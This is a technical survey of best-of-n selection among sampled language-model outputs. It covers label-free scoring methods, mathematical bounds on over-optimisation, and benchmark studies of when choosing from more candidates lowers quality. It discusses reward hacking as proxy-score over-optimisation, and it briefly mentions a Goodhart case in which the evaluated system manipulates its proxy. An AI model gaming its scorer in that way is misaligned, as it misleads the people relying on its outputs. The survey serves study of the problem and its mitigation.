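# Choosing among sampled AI outputs with a label-free score: best-of-n selection, its gains and over-optimisation

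## How best-of-n selection works and what a label-free score replaces

Best-of-n selection is a way to improve a language model's output without retraining the model. The model answers one prompt n times, a scorer gives each answer a number, and the system returns the answer with the highest number. The method works because language models generate text by sampling. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two answers to the same prompt can therefore differ, and one may be right while the other is wrong.

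The scorer is often a second model trained on human judgements. Researchers have also tried scores that need no human labels. These come from the model's own probabilities, agreement among its answers, its own ratings of those answers, or labels written by a model. Such scores save the cost of human labelling, and some of them select good answers. Others do no better than random selection, or slightly worse.

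### The procedure

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, write the algorithm down in five lines, which come to this:

1. Fix a prompt and a number n.
2. Draw n outputs independently from the model.
3. Compute a score for each output.
4. Find the output with the highest score.
5. Return that output and discard the rest.

The n outputs are the *candidates*, and the model that produces them is the *base model*. The procedure does not change the base model. All of the computation happens at the time of use, and it grows with n.

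Step 2 is useful only if the candidates differ. Engineers control how much they differ through the sampling temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less probable. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They found that a version with 679 million parameters did best at a temperature of 0.2 when it had one try and at 0.8 when it had a hundred.

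The *proxy score* is the number that step 3 computes. *Target quality* is what the user wants from the output. Examples in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) include agreement with human preference, passing a proof checker, and passing a suite of unit tests (small programs that run a piece of code and check its results). If the proxy score always ranked candidates by target quality, more candidates could only help, but real scores do not always rank them that way.

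### A right answer in the pool, and a scorer that finds it

Selection can fail because none of the sampled candidates is good, or because one is good but the score ranks another above it. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) use "coverage" for generating a good candidate and "precision" for identifying it.

Suppose each sample has a 25% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that eight samples are all wrong is 0.75⁸, or about 10%, so the chance that at least one is right is about 90%. This is called *pass@8*, and for a success rate p, pass@n = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. No selector can do better, since it can only return one of the samples. A random pick from the eight is right 25% of the time, the same as a single sample, so the extra samples don't help by themselves. A scorer that ranked every wrong answer above every right one would succeed only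 when all eight were right, which happens about 0.0015% of the time. Accuracy with eight samples can therefore be anywhere from almost zero to about 90%, depending on the scorer.

The 90% also depends on the one-in-four chance holding for every problem. A model that always solves a quarter of the problems and never solves the others has the same average success rate, but its pass@8 is 25%. Researchers therefore estimate pass@n for each problem and then average the estimates. Chen and colleagues generate N samples per problem, with N larger than n, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(N − c, n) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of n-sized subsets that contain no correct sample. Putting the observed success rate straight into 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ gives an estimate that is too low on average.

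A selector can fall far short of the ceiling. A refined version of Codex solved 37.7% of 164 hand-written programming problems with one sample each. With 100 samples per problem, at least one sample passed the unit tests on 77.5% of the problems. Chen and colleagues then selected a program without using tests. They averaged the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token in a program, and chose the program with the highest average. This solved 44.5% of the problems, achieving about a sixth of the possible improvement over a single sample. Using the sum instead of the average could do slightly worse than picking at random, probably because each extra token lowers the sum, so the rule favours short programs whether or not they work.

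Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. Coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample ends in the right final answer, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. They tried majority voting and reward models as selectors, and the best improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%, or about one more problem. Some of the coverage may be luck, because one right final answer among thousands is enough. In the same experiments, coverage for Pythia-160M, a tiny model, went from 0.27% with one sample to 57% with 10,000. Such luck matters less at 100 samples, where the gap between coverage and the selectors' accuracy already exceeded 40 points.

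A reliable checker closes the gap. In the same study, a model's success rate on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, using the benchmark's own tests to check each attempt. Without such a checker, sampling many answers shifts the bottleneck from generation to selection, according to *NEX* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026).

### From re-ranking to reward models

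The idea is older than today's language models. Speech recognisers and statistical translation systems listed their n most likely transcripts or translations, and a second model, too slow to run on every possibility, re-ordered the list. Search engineers likewise used people's ratings and clicks to train systems to rank results. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) traces its scoring method to that work on ranking.

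Stiennon's team, at OpenAI, paid people to compare pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and trained a *reward model* on the comparisons. A reward model takes a post x and a summary y and returns a number r(x, y). Training minimises −log σ(r(x, better) − r(x, worse)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The difference between two scores then predicts how likely a person is to prefer one summary to the other. A difference of 1 corresponds to about 73%. The team also used best-of-n selection to compare the reward model with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a summary written by a person. They selected summaries by each score at increasing values of n and asked people to judge the results. Human preference for the summaries selected by ROUGE peaked at a smaller n, and at a substantially lower rate, than for those selected by the reward model.

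A year later, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) used best-of-n in their best *WebGPT* system, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and wrote long answers to questions. It sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers and returned the one that a reward model ranked highest. People preferred the best of 64 to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. After reinforcement learning against a reward model, which changes the base model's weights, people preferred the trained model's answers to the base model's 58% of the time.

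People, automatic checkers and reward models are the usual scorers, and all have drawbacks. People are slow. Checkers exist for formal proofs and for code that comes with tests, but not for essays or most word problems. Reward models need data. Stiennon and colleagues released more than 64,000 comparisons, and their training set took thousands of hours of labellers' time. In *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) add that a reward model often needs as many parameters as the model whose outputs it scores, and that it becomes unreliable on outputs unlike those in its training data. A new task may have no labels, and on some tasks people cannot judge the outputs well enough to supply any.

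### Four sources of a score without labels

A label-free score takes the least extra computation when it comes from token probabilities, which the base model already computes as it writes. A scorer can average the log-probabilities of the chosen tokens, as in the Codex experiment. It can also use the whole distribution over possible next tokens at each step. Kang and colleagues do this with *self-certainty*, which is high when those distributions are far from uniform.

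In a *majority vote*, which many papers call self-consistency, software extracts the final answer from each candidate and returns the most frequent one. In effect, each candidate's score is the number of candidates that share its answer, so the score depends on the whole pool. The method needs answers that a program can match, so it suits arithmetic problems but not open-ended writing such as letters.

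A model can also judge its own candidates. Developers ask it whether a candidate is correct and use the probability it assigns to the token "yes" as the score, or they show it all the candidates and ask which is most consistent with the rest.

The remaining source is a reward model that developers train on *pseudo-labels*, which are model-generated labels that training treats as true. A simple method marks every candidate that agrees with the majority as correct and the rest as wrong, so the reward model also learns the majority's mistakes.

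Accuracy can depend heavily on which label-free score is used. *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* (2026) reports that, with 40 candidates from the same small model on grade-school mathematics, selection by likelihood reached 42.8% accuracy and a majority vote reached 90.2%. Labels are still useful when they are available. In *Do not be greedy, Think Twice* (2026), which studies extracting structured facts from documents, a selector trained on labelled data beat all the unsupervised selectors, which stayed far below a perfect selector.

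### What "label-free" means

A *label-free scorer* is a scorer built without human labels or reference answers for the task at hand. Many papers call such scorers "unsupervised", which suggests something stronger and is often not quite true.

A label-free score may still depend on human labels if the model was trained on them. Kang and colleagues compared confidence measures on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned with human preference data. When such a model judges its own answers, the result depends on many earlier human decisions about what a good answer looks like. Success with this kind of judge is therefore weak evidence about what a model could do without any human feedback in its training, though this is no reason to avoid using one.

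Tuning can also require labels. Kang and colleagues also propose a weighted vote, in which the candidate at rank r among N gets a weight of (N − r + 1)ᵖ. At p = 0 this is a plain majority vote, and at very large p the most confident candidate wins. The natural way to set p is to see which value gives the best accuracy on problems with known answers. Nakano and colleagues used human evaluations to help choose their sampling temperature. Khalaf and colleagues' method for finding the best n needs true scores as well as proxy scores.

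Even the formula for a label-free score can be chosen using labels. Kang's team chose self-certainty over several other measures partly because it selected more accurately on mathematics problems. This is ordinary research practice, and a formula chosen on one benchmark may well work on another. But a user with a new task and no answers cannot compare formulas this way, so it is worth checking whether someone without labels could have obtained any given label-free result.

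### Why the highest score can mislead

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. *Goodhart's law* now usually means that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four ways this happens. In the regressional case, the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone. In the extremal case, selection pushes into a range where the correlation no longer holds. In the causal case, the score follows a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and selection then yields longer answers that are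 no better. In the adversarial case, the system under evaluation actively manipulates the proxy. This risk is greater when the same score is also used for training, because plain best-of-n gives the base model no feedback from the scorer.

Label-free scores are vulnerable to these problems too. Kang and colleagues found that perplexity, which ranks candidates the same way as average log-probability, disproportionately favoured responses that contained no answer. Chen, Feng and colleagues found that accuracy first rises and then falls as entropy-based measures of a model's exploration increase. A score that always favoured more exploration would therefore rank candidates correctly over the lower part of the range but wrongly at the top, where best-of-n makes its selection.

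The *winner's curse* is the tendency, in an auction for something worth the same to every bidder, such as an oil field, for the highest bid to come from whoever overestimated its value most. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the same thing happens in decisions generally. When people choose the option with the highest estimated value, its true value falls short of that estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their example, reproduced in the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* entry, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With thirty such options, it would average about 2.

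In best-of-n, the winning score therefore increasingly overstates quality as n grows. The choice may still be good. If every option is worth zero, for example, choosing any of them loses nothing. Smith and Winkler's remedy, a Bayesian adjustment of the estimates, corrects the inflated score but does not change the ranking if the options have the same prior and the estimates are equally noisy.

*Over-optimisation* occurs when the proxy score keeps rising with n while target quality falls. Many papers call it reward hacking, and the number of candidates beyond which quality falls is the *turning point*. Huang and colleagues attribute it to scoring errors on rare outputs, which a small pool seldom contains. Scoring without human labels does not remove these errors. Kang and colleagues list reward hacking among the reasons to avoid reward models, but they acknowledge that a few candidates with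 spuriously high confidence can skew selection by self-certainty.

To measure how strongly a method selects, most researchers use the *KL divergence* between the outputs the system returns and the outputs the base model would ordinarily give. For distributions P and Q, it is KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]. This is the average, over outputs y drawn from P, of the logarithm of how many times more likely y is under P than under Q. It is zero when the distributions are identical, and swapping P and Q generally changes it.

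In the example with eight candidates, a perfect scorer raises the share of right answers from 25% to 90%. If answers are classed only as right or wrong, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.25) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.75), or about 0.95. A random pick gives zero for any n. A scorer that nearly always picked a wrong answer would give about 0.29. A positive divergence therefore shows that selection has changed the outputs, but not whether it has improved them.

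### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical results hold for every model and task that meets their assumptions, but they cannot establish that a particular scorer meets them. Benchmarks with known answers measure accuracy directly, but they mostly cover mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, and provide little evidence about tasks with no single right answer. Simulations use a large reward model in place of human preference, which lets researchers score thousands of candidates and find the point where choosing from more of them starts to make the selected output worse. But the reward model may differ from people in just the cases that matter.

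Human judgement is the most direct test for open-ended writing, but it is expensive and noisy. In the summarisation project of Stiennon and colleagues, even the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Training experiments use the score to change the base model, which usually optimises the score much harder than choosing among a few candidates does. These experiments can reveal flaws that selection does not, but a score that fails in training may still be good enough to pick one answer out of eight.

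## Mathematical results on picking the highest-scoring sample

### How strongly selection favours high scores

One can calculate how strongly best-of-n selection favours high-scoring outputs without knowing what the score measures. For a given prompt where no two different outputs have the same score, let F(y) be the probability that one sample from the base model scores no higher than output y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The system returns y when all n candidates score no higher than y, except when all n score strictly lower, so the probability of returning y is F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives this formula and uses it to measure how far selection shifts the outputs.

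Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely as it is under the base model. An output can be selected only if the base model generates it in at least one of the n tries, and the chance of that is at most n times the chance in a single try. With 64 candidates, an answer that the base model gives once in a million samples has at most a 64-in-a-million chance of being selected. This limit doesn't depend on the scorer, so it also applies to majority voting and any other method that returns one of the n candidates.

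A second limit concerns the winner's rank. Suppose the base model generates one extra output after the n candidates. Without ties, each of the n + 1 outputs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the extra one beats all the candidates with probability 1/(n + 1). The winner therefore scores higher than another output from the base model with probability n/(n + 1), which is also its expected percentile among the model's outputs. This is 80% for four candidates and 98.5% for 64. Ties, including those from duplicate outputs, can only lower this probability.

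The KL divergence from the base model follows from the same reasoning. Write the winner's percentile as a number u between 0 and 1. For an ordinary sample, u is uniform. For the best of n, its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, because all n candidates must fall at or below u. The divergence is the winner's average value of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹), or log n + (n − 1) times the average of log u. That last average is −1/n, so the result is

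log n − (n − 1)/n.

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The formula gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 3.17 for n = 64 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Going from 64 candidates to 1,000 takes almost sixteen times as much computation and adds less than 3 nats.

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper limit, and that the true value can be far lower. If a model has two possible outputs, each with probability one half, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as candidates are added. In general, the divergence levels off at log(1/q), where q is the base model's probability of generating the top-scoring output. The formula is accurate while the model is unlikely to generate the same output twice, as with long essays. In one test, they used a label-free score, the log-likelihood that a 9-billion-parameter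 Gemma model gave to its own responses. For a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already too high at about 20 candidates.

They also compare best-of-n with a method that keeps sampling until a candidate's score reaches a threshold. If a share w of the base model's outputs pass, this method has a divergence of log(1/w) and beats a fresh sample with probability 1 − w/2. At a divergence of 0.64 nats, it wins about 74% of the time, while best-of-four wins 80%. If the threshold is set so that the method needs four samples on average, it wins 87.5% of the time. Best-of-n therefore wins more often at the same divergence, but less often for the same average number of samples. These wins are measured by the proxy score, and a score that ranked answers alphabetically would produce the same win rates, so the comparisons provide no evidence about target quality.

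### Why noise alone does not cause a decline

The winner's curse inflates the winning score but does not by itself lower quality. In the simplest case to work out, quality and scoring error are independent normal variables.

Let quality Q have mean 0 and standard deviation σ_Q, let the error E have mean 0 and standard deviation σ_E, and let the score be S = Q + E. A standard result for normal variables gives the expected quality of an output with score s:

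E[Q | S = s] = s · σ_Q² / (σ_Q² + σ_E²).

The multiplier is positive, so a higher score always means higher expected quality. Write m_n for the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The winner's expected score is m_n · √(σ_Q² + σ_E²), and its expected quality is m_n · σ_Q² / √(σ_Q² + σ_E²). Both keep rising, because m_n does. If the error varies as much as quality does, and both standard deviations are 1, the figures are:

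| Candidates | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

Half of the apparent gain is real, and the rest is error. A noisier score slows the improvement but doesn't reverse it. Even when the error is ten times as variable as quality, the highest-scoring of 64 samples is still better than a single sample by 0.23 standard deviations.

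If we drop the independence assumption but keep the joint normal distribution, expected quality is still a linear function of the score. When the slope is positive, adding candidates always raises expected quality. When it is zero, adding candidates has no effect, and when it is negative, adding them lowers expected quality from the second candidate on. Expected quality therefore never rises at first and then falls under this model.

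If quality rises and then falls as n increases, the fall must therefore have some other cause. Possible causes include large errors on a few rare outputs, wrong answers whose scores vary more than those of right answers, and heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. Khalaf and colleagues give conditions under which quality changes direction at most once as n increases.

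### Coverage against scoring error

Huang and colleagues work out, without assuming normal distributions, how far the target quality of the selected output can fall short of what a better method would achieve. The answer depends on how readily the base model generates good outputs and on how large the scorer's errors are.

The first quantity is *coverage*, which is measured against a comparator, a distribution of outputs that one would like to match. C is the ratio of an output's probability under the comparator to its probability under the base model, averaged over outputs drawn from the comparator. A large C means poor coverage. If 20% of a base model's samples are correct and the comparator consists of only those correct samples, each of them is five times as likely under the comparator, so C = 5.

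The second quantity is ε², the average of (proxy score − quality)² over the base model's ordinary outputs. If quality runs from 0 to 1, and if one drops constants and logarithms, their theorem limits the shortfall to

C/n + √(n·ε²).

The first term falls as n grows because a larger pool is more likely to contain something as good as the comparator's outputs. Huang and colleagues prove this by imagining a sampler that approximates the comparator using the same n candidates. Best-of-n always picks the highest proxy score in the pool, so its score is at least as high as that sampler's. Its target quality can be lower than the comparator's only if the pool is too small for a good approximation or if the proxy scores are wrong.

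The second term is the cost of wrong scores on the outputs that best-of-n returns. It follows in three steps from the n-fold limit:

1. Let w(y) be the number of times more likely y is after selection than before. The average absolute error on selected outputs equals the average of w(y) · |error(y)| over the base model's outputs.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares. The average error on selected outputs is therefore at most √(average of w²) · √(ε²), with both averages over the base model's outputs.
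3. The average of w² over the base model's outputs equals the average of w over the selected outputs. Since w never exceeds n, this is at most n, which gives √(n·ε²).

A scorer can thus be accurate on ordinary outputs but inaccurate on selected ones. Suppose C = 5 and ε = 0.01. This ε would result if the scores were wrong by a full point on one output in 10,000 and perfect on the rest.

| Candidates | C/n | √(n·ε²) | Sum |
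|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.0005 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The sum is smallest at n = (2C/ε)^(2/3), which here is 100. At 10,000 candidates the sum is above 1, which guarantees nothing because no shortfall can exceed 1. With a less accurate scorer, at ε = 0.1, the best n drops to about 22 and the smallest sum is 0.70. A single sample from this base model has a shortfall of only 0.80, so the theorem would guarantee very little improvement. These are worst-case figures that omit constants, and an actual scorer may do much better.

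### How tight the limit is

An upper limit on the shortfall does not prove that selection ever does this badly. Huang and colleagues therefore construct examples in which it does. One has only three possible outputs. With n = 100, C = 5 and ε = 0.01, they are:

| Output | Base probability | Quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 20% | 1 | 0.984 |
| Overrated | 0.5% | 0.9 | 1 |
| Poor | 79.5% | 0 | 0 |

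The mean squared error is exactly 0.0001, as required. The overrated output appears among 100 candidates about 39% of the time and is selected whenever it appears, so the expected loss is about 0.039, close to two-fifths of the 0.10 that the theorem allows for scoring error. With ten candidates, it would appear only about 5% of the time.

However, the construction uses a different overrated output for each number of candidates n, one about as rare as an output can be and still appear in a pool of that size. With the scorer in the table, the loss from drawing a million candidates would be only 0.1, because the overrated output is only 0.1 worse than the best one. Someone who knows only ε cannot rule out a large loss at large n, but the result does not show that any particular scorer gets worse indefinitely as n grows.

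Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, prove a different limit, which stays finite. They convert both the proxy score and quality into percentiles of the base model's outputs, since only the ranking affects which candidate wins. Let d be the largest difference between an output's two percentiles. Let A be one divided by the base probability of the output that the scorer likes most, and let B be the same for the truly best output. The shortfall is then at most

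d·(√A + √B) + √(2 log(1 + (A − 1)/n)).

The second part shrinks as n grows, while the first does not change. But d is a worst case over all outputs, whereas ε² is an average. If the highest-scoring output has a base probability of one in 10,000, then √A is 100, and the limit is useful only if no output's percentile is wrong by more than one point. For long texts, where any single output is extremely improbable, the limit will usually be too loose to be useful.

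Huang and colleagues also prove that for any selection method that has only the samples, their scores and their probabilities, there is a problem on which the shortfall is at least ¼·√(C·ε²), which shrinks in proportion to ε. Best-of-n can do worse, because for every n there is a problem with good coverage on which its shortfall is at least about ε^(2/3), ignoring constants and logarithms. When ε is 0.01, ε^(2/3) is about 0.046.

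The reason is that a large n is necessary to find rare good outputs but also gives more weight to rare scoring errors. This conflict matters less on tasks where an answer is either right or wrong. Suppose the comparator samples only the base model's correct answers, making each one more likely than under the base model by the same factor. In that case, Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n comes close to the best possible rate.

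### Limiting the scorer's influence with a χ² penalty

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, gives the two jobs to separate settings. The number of candidates n determines how much computation the method uses, and a second number, β, determines how far it trusts the score. The method aims for the distribution of outputs that maximises

average proxy score − β · χ²,

where χ² is half the average of (w − 1)² over the base model's outputs, and w is again the number of times more likely an output has become. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument explains this choice. The average scoring error on the returned outputs depends on the average of w², and χ² increases with exactly that average. A penalty on the KL divergence restrains large values of w much less, because it depends on their logarithm.

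The solution multiplies each output's base probability by (score − λ)/β, or by zero if its score is below λ, with λ set so that the probabilities add up to 1. For example, if a base model has four equally likely answers that score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, then at β = 0.1, λ is 0.5, and the method returns the top answer 75% of the time and the second-best 25% of the time. At β = 0.5, λ is 0, and the four probabilities are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Best-of-n with a large pool would return the top answer almost every time.

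To approximate this distribution, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. Draw n candidates, score them, and calculate λ from their scores.
2. Go through a set of n candidates in order, and accept each one with a probability proportional to its multiplier.
3. Return the first candidate accepted. If there is none, return one more sample from the base model.

In the experiments, Huang and colleagues used the same candidates for both stages, and used best-of-n when the algorithm accepted nothing. Drawing more candidates improves the approximation without increasing the score's influence, because β caps the multipliers.

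Ignoring constant factors, the shortfall is guaranteed to be at most √(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β. Setting β to ε/√C balances the last two terms and reduces the total to the order of √(C·ε²), which matches the limit for all methods. For C = 5 and ε = 0.01, this is about 0.02, compared with 0.15 for best-of-n at its best n. Reaching this guarantee takes a few hundred candidates, and adding more does not weaken it. Actual accuracy can still fall as candidates are added if it starts above the guaranteed level, and the ideal β depends on C and ε, which users seldom know.

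Huang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems. They generated about 20,000 responses per problem and repeatedly drew smaller pools from them. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single sample, for pools of up to 8,192 candidates. OASST is a small reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, and ArmoRM is a stronger one trained from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

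| Base model | OASST, best-of-n | OASST, pessimistic | ArmoRM, best-of-n | ArmoRM, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | +0.3 | +5.9 | +4.8 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | +4.2 | +63.7 | +53.2 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | +5.2 | +30.5 | +29.7 |

With the weak scorer, best-of-n did worse than not selecting at all, and the pessimistic method removed this loss. With the strong scorer, the pessimistic method was less accurate than best-of-n, considerably so for Mistral-7B. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because the table reports its results at the best β, which required known answers to find, while best-of-n used a fixed and very large n. When Huang and colleagues tuned n as well, the two methods performed about equally, as the theory predicts for tasks with right and wrong answers. The practical benefit of the pessimistic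 method is therefore mostly protection against choosing too large an n.

Aminian and colleagues study a softer version of best-of-n, which picks a candidate at random with probability proportional to exp(β · score), so a larger β gives more weight to the score. They gave a one-billion-parameter model prompts designed to provoke harmful output, sampled up to 256 responses to each, and used another language model to judge harmlessness. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n and the softer version declined less. The effect was small, with harmlessness staying between roughly 0.48 and 0.52 on a normalised scale. With a strong reward model, harmlessness ranged from about 0.5 to 0.85.

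### The highest-scoring right answer against the highest-scoring wrong one

For one GSM8K problem, Huang and colleagues plotted the scores of right and wrong answers separately. With the reward model ArmoRM, the highest-scoring wrong answer scored below the highest-scoring right one, so picking the top answer from a large enough pool would always give a right answer. The reward model's average error doesn't predict this well, because the choice depends only on the highest scores in each group.

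Best-of-n succeeds when the highest score among the correct answers exceeds the highest among the wrong ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) base their analysis on this comparison in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. If a share p of samples is correct, a pool of n contains about np correct answers and n(1 − p) wrong ones.

What happens at small n can differ from what happens at large n. Let a be the probability that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one. With two candidates, selection succeeds if both are right, or if one is right and wins. The probability of success is p² + 2p(1 − p)a, which exceeds p by p(1 − p)(2a − 1). The second candidate therefore helps exactly when a is above one half. At large n, the outcome depends on which group has more outputs with extremely high scores. Together these give four patterns:

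| From one candidate to two | As n grows without limit | Typical curve |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises | Approaches 100% | Steady improvement |
| Accuracy falls | Approaches 100% | A dip, then improvement |
| Accuracy rises | Approaches 0% | Improvement, then decline |
| Accuracy falls | Approaches 0% | Steady decline |

Accuracy can also settle somewhere in between if the two groups' top scores are closely matched. If both groups have normally distributed scores, this happens only when the two distributions are identical.

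The third pattern is over-optimisation, and in the normal case its conditions are simple. Let right answers have mean score μc and standard deviation σc, and let wrong answers have μw and σw. Accuracy rises and then falls if μc > μw and σw > σc, so that right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more. The maximum of n normal draws is roughly the mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations. The wrong answers' maximum starts lower but grows faster. Setting the two maxima equal gives an estimate of the turning point:

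n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)).

This is consistent with the earlier result about independent normal variables, which applies when the quality of all outputs follows one normal distribution. Here, quality takes only two values, and the spread of the scores differs between them.

The estimate is very sensitive to the difference in spread. If the means differ by 1, n* is e², or about 7, when the spreads differ by 0.5, about 260 when they differ by 0.3, and over 250,000 when they differ by 0.2.

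The formula is also only a leading-order approximation and omits corrections that fade slowly as n grows. For seven draws, √(2 log 7) is 1.97, while the true expected maximum is 1.35. Yano and colleagues note that n* is not the exact point of highest accuracy, although it agreed well with the observed peak in their simulations. Direct calculation with half of the samples correct and σc = 1 shows that n* can be far from the peak. With a spread gap of 0.5, accuracy peaks at about 65% with five candidates, close to the estimate of 7, then returns to 50% at around 60 candidates and falls to about 21% at 1,000. With a spread gap of 0.3, the estimate is 260, but accuracy peaks at about 71% with roughly 16 candidates and has fallen to 64% by 256.

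Even when the error rate approaches zero as n grows, an imperfect scorer makes it fall slowly. With a perfect selector and a 25% success rate, every two or three extra samples halve the error rate. If correct and wrong answers have normally distributed scores with standard deviations σc and σw, and r = σc/σw > 1, the error rate falls roughly in proportion to 1/n^(r² − 1). For r = 1.2, halving it takes nearly five times as many samples.

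### A test on 2,878 problem–model pairs

Yano and colleagues tested the theory on responses that Brown and colleagues had published, 10,000 for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. The problems come from school and competition mathematics, formal proofs and programming contests. Six reward models scored the responses. For each n, the team drew n responses at random, picked the one with the highest score, and repeated this 1,000 times.

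Right answers had the higher mean score in 89% of cases. In 71% of cases, right answers had the higher mean but wrong answers had the larger spread, which is the condition for accuracy to decline eventually. Yet overall accuracy mostly kept rising as the number of candidates grew. With the smallest Skywork reward model, it rose from 32.6% at 32 candidates to 37.3% at 8,192.

The turning-point formula suggests one reason. When another Skywork model scored Pythia-12B's answers to competition mathematics problems, the average scores of right and wrong answers differed by 4.4 points, while the variances were 19 and 20. With variances this close, reaching the turning point would take far more samples than anyone could draw. The assumption that scores are normally distributed is also often wrong. The scores of wrong answers passed a normality test on only about 5% of problems with one reward model,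 and on 45% with another.

Accuracy also fell sharply on some problems, which the overall figure does not show. On the subset where accuracy declined, the smallest Skywork model's selections were correct 15.8% of the time with 32 candidates and 3.7% with 8,192. The fall is partly this large because the researchers chose the subset for its declining accuracy. Still, it shows that the best n differs between problems, so a single n for a whole benchmark must be too large for some problems and too small for others.

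Yano and colleagues propose a rule for stopping early that needs no correct answers:

1. After each new candidate, fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores so far.
2. Treat the cluster with the higher mean as the right answers and the other as the wrong ones.
3. If the lower cluster has the larger spread, estimate n* from the two clusters.
4. Stop once there are at least 32 candidates and their number has reached the estimate. Return the one with the highest score.

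With a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI and a maximum of 8,192 candidates, the rule saved 32% of the sampling and raised overall accuracy from 34.3% to 35.0%. On the declining subset, where more sampling hurts, it raised accuracy from 5.7% to 11.6%. Stopping every problem at 32 candidates would have given 19.0% on that subset but only 31.5% overall. The rule therefore recovers part of the loss on the subset and gives up little on the other problems. With the three Skywork models for which the paper gives full results, the rule saved 21% to 28% of the sampling and changed overall accuracy at the largest budget by less than 0.1 percentage points.

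The rule assumes that the higher-scoring cluster is the correct one, which was false in 11% of cases. If it is false and correct answers have the larger spread, stopping early does harm because accuracy would have recovered later. This happened in only 1.4% of cases. If wrong answers have both the higher mean and the larger spread, the rule never stops early, and sampling continues while accuracy falls.

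### What a label-free scorer is likely to break

The six reward models in that test ranked near the top of a public benchmark. Their developers had trained them to tell good answers from bad ones, so right answers usually scored higher, as expected. The stopping rule uses no labels itself, but its success depends on a scorer trained with them. With a label-free scorer, the higher-scoring cluster may well be the wrong one. For example, a model that has learned a misconception may give the wrong answer with high confidence and the right answer with low confidence. A confidence score then favours the wrong answer, and this can't be detected from the scores alone.

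Misconceptions also undermine the guarantee of Huang and colleagues, which is useful only if ε² is small. Suppose that 40% of a model's samples give the same wrong answer, and that the scorer rates that answer close to 1 when its quality is 0. Then ε² is about 0.4, and √(n·ε²) passes 1 at three candidates. Keeping n small gives little protection, because even a small pool will probably contain the wrong answer. The χ² penalty also helps little, because it discourages selecting outputs that the base model seldom generates, and this one is common.

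The assumption that a score's error is independent of answer quality is equally doubtful when the same model writes and scores the answers. A gap in the model's knowledge can make an answer wrong and its score too high. A separately trained reward model may or may not share that gap.

The percentile formula and the analysis of Yano and colleagues apply only to scores that give each output a fixed number, such as average log-probability and self-certainty. They do not apply to a majority vote, though the n-fold limit still does. Ties are common when a model rates its own answers on a short scale. If it gives the top rating to 30% of its outputs, the winner's expected percentile cannot exceed 85%, however large n is. If ties are broken at random, no output becomes more than about 3.3 times as likely as in a single sample, so a coarse score limits the possible harm as well as the possible gain.

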